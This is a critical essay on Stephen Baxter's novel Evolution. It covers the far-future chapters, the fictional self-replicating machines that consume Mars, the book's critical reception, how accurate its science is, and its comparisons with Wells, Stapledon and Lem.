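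Snowy's own team is the most persuasive answer to Seddon. They have modern brains, full command of English and military training, but they still cannot live well because they lack the knowledge that even a poor band of foragers would have inherited. Intelligence is less useful without that knowledge. But foragers do build it up, given time and language, so the argument depends on the loss of language, which is its weakest step. It would have been easier to believe that the brain shrank slowly over hundreds of thousands of years and that speech faded with it. Baxter told *Vector* in 2010 that three million years is too short to turn a cormorant into a penguin. Seddon wonders whether Baxter meant the chapter partly as a satire on "dumbing down", which would explain why the decline is so fast.

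### Thirty million years

Baxter told *Vector* that sixty million years can turn "a squirrelly thing" into an elephant or a whale. In the novel, some post-humans have become elephant-like by the time of Remembrance, 30 million years from now. By then, rodents have taken over the predatory roles of cats, wolves and tyrannosaurs, and have driven primates to extinction nearly everywhere. The exception is East Africa, which split from the rest of the continent before the rodents spread, giving its primates time to adapt.

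Remembrance belongs to a hairy species that lives in trees and decorates its nests with broken glass to keep predators away. A giant bird carries her off, and on her way home she falls into a pit dug by mole folk, blind and hairless post-humans who live in underground colonies where most females are sterile. Bipedal rodents called mouse-raptors farm other post-humans, which graze in herds, by protecting and eating them. Carey notices that Baxter uses "man" and "woman" for these animals, though he withheld the words from the primates before *Homo*, so a creature with almost no brain is still a "mole woman".

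The chapter ends as the asteroid Eros approaches the Earth. Remembrance sees the light, as Purga once saw the comet, but cannot know what it means. An American space probe that landed on Eros in 2001 is still there. TV Tropes attributes the collision to the absence of Mars, which had steadied the asteroid's orbit. However, in 1996 Patrick Michel and colleagues calculated that Eros could begin to cross the Earth's orbit within about two million years even with Mars still in place.

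### Ultimate and her tree

Ultimate lives 500 million years from now in what used to be Montana, on a supercontinent that is nearly all red desert. Her people are small, monkey-like and all functionally female. Each group depends on a borametz tree. The tree feeds its primates through a root attached to the belly, drugs them, mixes their genes and controls when they breed. The primates bring the tree water, salt and nutrients and carry its seeds to good ground. The partnership began in Remembrance's time, when colonies of mole folk stored and planted the seeds of an earlier borametz in return for sap.

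The tree starts to absorb Ultimate's infant. She pulls the child free and escapes into the desert with a companion, Cactus. A huge, nearly transparent amphibian kills Cactus. Ultimate reaches a drying sea, finds the hardened footprints of another of her kind, and learns there is nowhere better to go. She returns and gives up the child. Darlington contrasts her with Juna, who left her people 9,600 years ago to save a baby and succeeded. No primate breeds after Ultimate, and her group and its tree soon die.

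Recent modelling suggests that Baxter's mammals last too long and his plants die too soon. In *Climate extremes likely to drive land mammal extinction during next supercontinent assembly*, Alexander Farnsworth and colleagues (2023) simulated the climate about 250 million years from now, when the continents may have joined again. The Sun will be about 2.5% brighter, volcanic activity should raise carbon dioxide, and most of the land will lie far from the moderating effect of the sea. Together these make most of the supercontinent too hot for mammals, leaving 8% to 16% of it habitable. The team expected a mass extinction of mammals.

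Ultimate lives twice as far ahead. She could survive, since the model left some refuges and used the heat tolerance of present-day mammals, while her species sleeps inside a tree's closed leaves and drinks its sap. But her species would need luck over a very long period. The Sun will be only about 5% brighter in 500 million years, so TV Tropes is right to complain that Baxter makes it too fierce. Still, the simulation suggests that a red desert does not require a much fiercer Sun if the continents have joined.

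Plants appear to have more time. Researchers long expected them to die out in about a billion years, because a warmer climate speeds up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air until photosynthesis fails. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (R. J. Graham, Itay Halevy and Dorian Abbot, 2024) found that if weathering responds only weakly to temperature, the decline in carbon dioxide slows and for a while reverses. Land plants could then last 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until heat kills them. On that estimate, the trees in Baxter's novel could survive another billion years, though probably without any primates.

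### The replicators

While biological intelligence disappears, a mechanical kind develops by accident. The first replicator, Johnnie, lands on Mars during Joan's conference. Its builders named it after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine might copy itself. In his design, the machine follows a set of instructions to build a new machine, then copies the instructions into it. Any error in copying the instructions passes to all the machines descended from the new one, as a mutation does.

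Johnnie's task is to prepare Mars for colonists by making homes, air, water and food. A project member tells Joan that Johnnie and his "sons" will cost nothing more and that he is "autonomous", a word that strikes her. After Rabaul no new orders come, so the machines go on copying themselves. Some of their changes are copying errors. Others are modifications that they try out and keep or drop, because their makers designed them to learn. Their evolution therefore partly differs from Purga's, because one machine can pass what it learns directly to the next.

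Within a few centuries the replicators have used up Mars, and Sidewise cannot find it in the sky. Seddon objects that a planet may be below the horizon, though he grants that Sidewise happens to be right. A one-tonne machine would need only about 69 doublings to match the mass of Mars. Getting enough energy would be harder, because lifting all of Mars out of its own gravity would take as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in roughly seven million years. The replicators would need fusion, or huge collectors in space, very early on. Baxter does give them fusion drives, solar sails and antimatter engines.

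The replicators spread to other stars and become self-aware, but the memories they hand down grow less reliable as later generations overwrite them or copy them badly. After 500 million years they no longer know where they came from. A spherical envoy comes to Earth to find out. It sees signs that intelligence once existed there and meets Ultimate, a descendant of the people who built Johnnie, but it does not make the connection and leaves disappointed. Neither can recognise the other, because Ultimate's ancestors lost the knowledge through the same process of copying and change that erased the replicators' history.

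Bacteria outlast all other life on Earth. As the Sun heats up, impacts throw rocks containing bacteria into space, and some eventually reach a young world in another system, where evolution starts again. Their arrival there is the least likely event in the last part of the book. *Exchange of Meteorites (and Life?) Between Stellar Systems* (Melosh, 2003) concluded that probably no rock from a terrestrial planet in our solar system has ever landed on a terrestrial planet around another star. Rocks move between neighbouring planets much more easily, but in Baxter's far future Earth's neighbours are dying too.

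### Baxter's own view, and Joan's

Speaking for himself, Baxter has been more hopeful than this plot suggests. In the 1999 interview on his official website, he called optimism a question of timescale. He said that the threat of global nuclear war seemed to be receding, but that population, food production and water use were all heading the wrong way. He thought the next century was "probably the bottleneck". If people came through it and began to reach other worlds, he saw no limit to what could follow. He told Palmer in 2005 that humanity must become a spacefaring species and move mining and energy generation off the Earth, leaving the planet to its biosphere. He said the alternative "could be awful" and cited Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, a history of societies that failed.

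The novel resembles the bad outcome in that forecast, with its crisis coming in 2031, inside the bottleneck. Baxter told *Vector* that his books had always contained hope, if sometimes only the "cold consolation" that a doomed humanity would have godlike descendants. In *Evolution* even that consolation is strange, because the only descendants to leave Earth and travel between the stars are robots, while humanity's biological descendants live on a tree.

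The epilogue returns to Joan, now 52, and Lucy in the Galápagos, where they rescue children who have run wild since the wartime evacuation. Joan believes that the human era is over. Lucy complains that her mother's view of life is "so godless" and cannot accept that the world is only a vast machine. Joan allows that there may be room for a God, though not one who keeps intervening, and asks whether the story isn't "wonderful enough on its own". Harrison reads this exchange as the book's final comment on itself, and thinks the choice between the two views may depend partly on which kind of story a person prefers.

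Lucy also asks her mother whether she has been happy. Joan says yes, because she has been able to see some way into the past, which none of the creatures before her could do, and because she is sure that life of some kind will go on. She knows nothing of Ultimate or the bacteria, and her answer does not depend on people surviving.

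## How reviewers and scientists read the book

*Evolution* was reviewed in the American trade journals, several national newspapers and the specialist science fiction press. Author Wars lists reviews by David Langford (*The New York Review of Science Fiction*, April 2003), Robert J. Sawyer (the same magazine, September 2003) and Gary K. Wolfe (*Locus*, in the month the book was published). The book was mostly passed over for awards. Harrison partly blames bad luck, since it came out in the same year as strong candidates for the Arthur C. Clarke Award such as *The Scar* and *The Separation*.

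Several of the newspaper reviews are now found mainly as extracts on sales pages, which omit some of the criticism. The full review in Publishers Weekly mentions "a tendency toward preachiness", but the bookseller Powell's replaces that phrase with an ellipsis and keeps the praise on either side. Penguin Random House (2003) quotes only the word "Spectacular" from *The New York Times*, although Powell's includes a remark by the paper's reviewer, Gerald Jonas, that Baxter's reach obviously exceeds his grasp.

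### Is it a novel?

Kirkus Reviews (2002) thought it "a stretch" to call the book a novel and described it as a collection of animated dioramas with a token frame. Some admirers describe it similarly. Haupt (2012), in *Book Review*, found no protagonist or suspenseful plot, only an intense interest in the subject to keep a reader going, but still considered the time extremely well spent. He suggested calling it "speculative natural history fiction". Prehistoric Pulp's *Evolution by Stephen Baxter (2003)* (2017) compares it to Ray Bradbury's *The Martian Chronicles*, a book of linked stories.

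Anyone who defends the book as a novel has to find something that continues from one chapter to the next. Jonas, in the extract at Powell's, proposes evolution as the protagonist. Darlington proposes the selfish gene, and Harrison relies on the narrator's voice. But neither evolution nor a gene can want anything, so a reader still has to care about the animals. Deighton found it difficult to care about them. He thought Baxter had designed his characters too pragmatically, to fill assigned niches, and that the early chapters could read like a lecture transcript.

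Harrison replies that the form suits the subject because evolution has no climax, and Baxter shows this by passing the present day without stopping. That explains why the book lacks a conventional arc, but it doesn't help a reader who finds an episode dull. In his earlier review, Harrison had conceded that the quality was uneven and that one could skip any segment without losing the story, but he still found the whole "hugely rewarding".

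He also defends the repetition, arguing that when the same struggles recur millions of years apart, they show how lasting the influence of biology is. Prehistoric Pulp complained that each chapter seems to follow an outcast who makes a major breakthrough at the very end. This is exaggerated, since Purga invents nothing and Dig's whole world freezes. But Baxter does often reuse one plot, in which a young character is separated from its group. Noth loses his troop, a bushfire cuts Far off from her people, a blizzard does the same to Jahna, and a giant bird carries Remembrance away from hers. Harrison's defence works for hunger and rivalry, which no animal escapes, but it is harder to extend to this plot, because that is a storyteller's habit.

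Readers disagree about whether the animals are easy to sympathise with. Philobiblon's *The human race* compares the book to Edward Rutherfurd's *London* and James Michener's *The Source*, sagas that bring in a new cast every few chapters, and says that even Baxter's more primitive creatures quickly win sympathy. Whyte thought it hard to identify with creatures that cannot think unless the author makes them falsely human, and he liked the human chapters best. Regina Schroeder of *Booklist*, in another extract at Powell's, singled out the death of the dinosaurs and the post-human future. Readers of a collection of stories are likely to have different favourites, and the comparison with *The Martian Chronicles* seems about right.

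### How bleak is it?

Kirkus Reviews concludes that the novel is "glum, dyspeptic, and depressing". Carey agrees and tells her readers to avoid it. She likens Baxter to George Washington in the musical *1776*, whose reports from the field could "depress a hyena". She objects to the unhappy ending and to the book's portrayal of modern humans. Their character, she finds, steadily worsens after they arrive, and civilisation falls before anyone has even reached Mars. She believes that Baxter intended this negative view of people.

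Publishers Weekly also noticed the violence, which it called frequently repetitive, but thought the book rose above it to "a grim and stoic grandeur" and had humanity's best interests at heart. Its reviewer thought that, for Baxter, empathy defines true humanity, and linked this to the hope at Joan's conference for a "globalization of empathy". Publishers Weekly is probably right that Joan wants this, but terrorists break up the conference, which gives little support to her hope, and Carey is probably right about what happens to it. Harrison adds that empathy has a downside in the novel well before Joan's time, since the growing ability to imagine other minds comes with hostility to outsiders.

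Penguin Random House's page for the book quotes the most cheerful verdict, from *The Denver Post*, which called it "magisterial and uplifting". "Uplifting" is hard to reconcile with Ultimate handing her child back to the tree, but the extract describes a sampling of 65 million years, which takes the story only as far as the present. *The Washington Post*, quoted on the same page, refers to "the triumph of life", which fits the ending better if bacteria are included.

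P. D. Smith wrote in *The Guardian* that Baxter leaves the reader with a "memorable yet unsettling sense of our insignificance", according to the extract at Powell's. The Kirkus reviewer may have come away with much the same feeling as Smith, who counted it in the book's favour. A blogger who reviewed the book in 2007 called it disturbing and one of the most remarkable of the past decade. A reader commented on the review that they were depressed for almost two weeks because the story "made too much sense".

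Some of the gloom concerns women. Whyte observed that many of the viewpoint characters are female but that only the males seem to have orgasms. Harrison says this is not strictly correct but matches how the novel can feel. He writes that almost every episode includes a moment of joy, but hardship and the politics of primate groups nearly always overshadow it, and the females routinely fare worse. In Juna's chapter the narrator says that hunter-gatherers had briefly escaped "the ancient prison of the primate male hierarchies" and that the first towns brought it back. Harrison says this passage sounds like the story of the Fall only when taken alone, because Baxter has just shown hunter-gatherers at length, and they were not living in Eden. In the chapter before Juna's, a Neanderthal shelters a hunter-gatherer's children, and their father beats him to death while he sleeps.

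Carey found little humour in the frame story beyond what she calls nasty "Tuckerizations", the science fiction custom of naming characters after real people. The characters Pickersgill and Alison Scott share their names with two well-known British fans. Baxter may have meant the Pickersgill reference kindly, since he told Vector that he spent far too long going through yellowing fanzines in Greg Pickersgill's fan room at the 2001 Eastercon, the British national convention. Harrison sees another joke in the name of humanity's first king, the Potus. In the same issue of Vector, the critic Graham Sleight argues that Baxter's reputation as the heir of Arthur C. Clarke hides his sense of humour, and quotes the six-word story in which Baxter summed up his world-view: "Big bang. No god. Fadeout. End."

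### Does the science help?

No working scientist seems to have published a review of the novel, although evolutionary biologists checked the manuscript for Baxter. The people who have publicly assessed its science are well-read amateurs.

Deane Rink, who has worked on science programmes for American public television, says he is "not a credentialed scientist" but has studied evolution for decades. He thought the science in the chapters set in the past was sound. He found the last fifth of the book fascinating but less convincing, because filling a gap between known points is safer than projecting beyond them. That is sensible as a general rule, but the past chapters contain wild inventions too. Philobiblon, who admired the research, thought the whip-cracking dinosaurs "one step too far". The past chapters are also the ones readers can check for errors.

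Seddon does so several times. Juna's city, with its king and idle ruling family, is based on Çatalhöyük in Turkey. Seddon says archaeologists have found no civic centre there, and that its people seem to have lived roughly as equals in something more like a large village. He adds that states with rigid classes appeared only some millennia later. If he is right, Baxter has placed the return of hierarchy, a turning point in his history of human society, much too early.

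Elsewhere, the research has changed since Baxter wrote. He made Purga nocturnal, as most researchers then thought the earliest primates were. Seddon cites a 2005 study of the genes for light-sensitive proteins in the eye. An animal active only at night has little use for colour vision, so damage to some of these genes builds up unchecked. If today's nocturnal primates had all inherited the habit from one nocturnal ancestor, each lineage should have about the same amount of damage. The amount varied considerably, which suggests that they became nocturnal at different times and that their common ancestor was active by day.

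Whyte objects that readers cannot tell which parts to trust. Baxter says he did not intend a textbook, but Whyte answers that a textbook might have been better, because it would have helped readers separate daring speculation from conventional wisdom. He also wanted maps of the drifting continents and pictures of the animals, since some chapters seem to introduce a dozen new species in their first few pages. For example, Prehistoric Pulp lists as trivia that Baxter's dinosaurs are cold-blooded, while most dinosaur fiction since the 1980s had made them warm-blooded. A newcomer would be unlikely to guess that this was disputed. The problem matters because people did use the book to learn. Haupt says he learned "immeasurably" from it, and the blogger of 2007 would have made it required reading in introductory biology. Seddon's long commentary supplies much of what Whyte wanted, but it appeared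 six years after the novel.

Whyte also doubts that scientific accuracy adds anything to the book as literature, though he thinks its interest comes from the research. Baxter offered something like a reply when he told Vector that people cannot feel that a scientific idea is true until someone can make a story out of it. His friend, the biologist Jack Cohen, describes science education as lies told to children. Baxter prefers to call it stories told to children, which lay a foundation for deeper understanding later. On this view, the facts matter because the reader's feeling ought to attach to something real. But the novel's power does not depend on its accuracy. Harrison, for example, thinks Mother's chapter is the pivot of the book, although it rests on a theory that specialists dispute.

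Before Baxter's book appeared, the palaeontologist Henry Gee had raised a deeper difficulty in *Deep Time* (2000). He argued that fossils are too thinly scattered across geological time for anyone to link them into a story of ancestors and descendants. Gee was writing about science, and a novelist may invent such a story, but his argument still applies to any reader who takes the line of descent from Purga to Joan as a scientific finding.

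### Wells, Stapledon and the machines

The SF Encyclopedia compares the novel's future to the decline in Wells's *The Time Machine* and considers Baxter's version more closely argued. Its entry *Prehistoric SF* also groups the novel with works such as Christine Brooke-Rose's *Subscript* (1999), which starts with a cell and stops before farming. Nicholas Ruddick, whose formula for the novel Harrison found limiting, regards prehistoric fiction as a sister genre of science fiction. BSLS's *Ruddick, Nicholas, The Fire in the Stone* explains that he thinks both genres are about what it means to be human, and that prehistoric fiction looks for the answer in the past.

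Harrison prefers to read the novel alongside the historian Daniel Lord Smail, who argues that history need not begin with writing, because bones, stone tools and DNA also carry information about the past. Baxter goes further and challenges the line between humans and the animals that preceded them. Harrison calls *Evolution* one of the most significant science fiction novels of the century so far because it so clearly expresses what Joan tells her daughter in the epilogue, that the story of life is wonderful enough by itself. Whyte sees the novel as a darker version of the world histories of Wells, Shaw and Stapledon, and says that others have done this sort of thing much better, as Baxter himself did in *The Time Ships*.

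Reviewers who otherwise liked the book disagree about how it compares with Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), which follows eighteen human species over some two billion years. Seddon thinks the comparison is misplaced, because Baxter writes about bodies and social groups while Stapledon was interested in culture and philosophy. Deighton calls the novel an intellectual undertaking, but "not on a Stapledonian scale". Darlington calls it a Stapledonian tour that perhaps falls a little short, but finds it bolder in one respect, because only Baxter dares to wipe out consciousness completely. That claim is too strong, since the replicators become self-aware, although no human mind survives. Darlington and Seddon both compare the borametz tree to Brian Aldiss's *Hothouse* (1962), in which small people live joined to a tree by umbilical cords.

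The literary scholar Mariusz Pisarski (2021), in *Human, super-human, anti-human*, gives the clearest account of how Baxter departs from the older writers. He begins with the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's essay "The Last Judgment" (1927), in which people facing the destruction of the Earth re-engineer their bodies to live on other planets. The descendants who succeed have merged into a super-organism and regard the loss of the Earth as unimportant. Stapledon's humans also remake themselves repeatedly. In both writers' work, people act together and direct their own evolution.

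In Pisarski's reading, Baxter's humans fail to act together, and evolution then takes its own course. The scientists of 2031 are stuck between hard-line environmentalists and rich parents with designer babies. Haldane's super-organism is reduced to a tree and its primates, which Pisarski considers a grotesque version of the dream of living in harmony with nature. The "clear winner" is a machine, and here he finds a parallel in the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, who separated evolutionary progress from evolutionary success. Insects have progressed less than humans, but they have survived planetary disasters with little change, so they are more successful if survival is the measure. Lem expected machines to do better still, and Pisarski thinks the novel supports him.

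The essay has some slips. Pisarski writes that the novel has nine "books" and that a single eruption is enough to end civilisation, whereas in the novel the ecosystem is already failing before the eruption and wars follow it. The second slip affects his argument. He concludes that Baxter treats the human impact on the planet's history as ultimately marginal, but in the plot people help to ruin the biosphere and their machines consume Mars.

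The bacteria that outlast all other life on Earth are also winners by Lem's measure. Pisarski does not mention them, but they strengthen his main contrast. Stapledon's last humans, facing their own end, design a seed of life and send it out among the stars. In Baxter's novel nobody is left to do that, and the bacteria reach their new world by accident.
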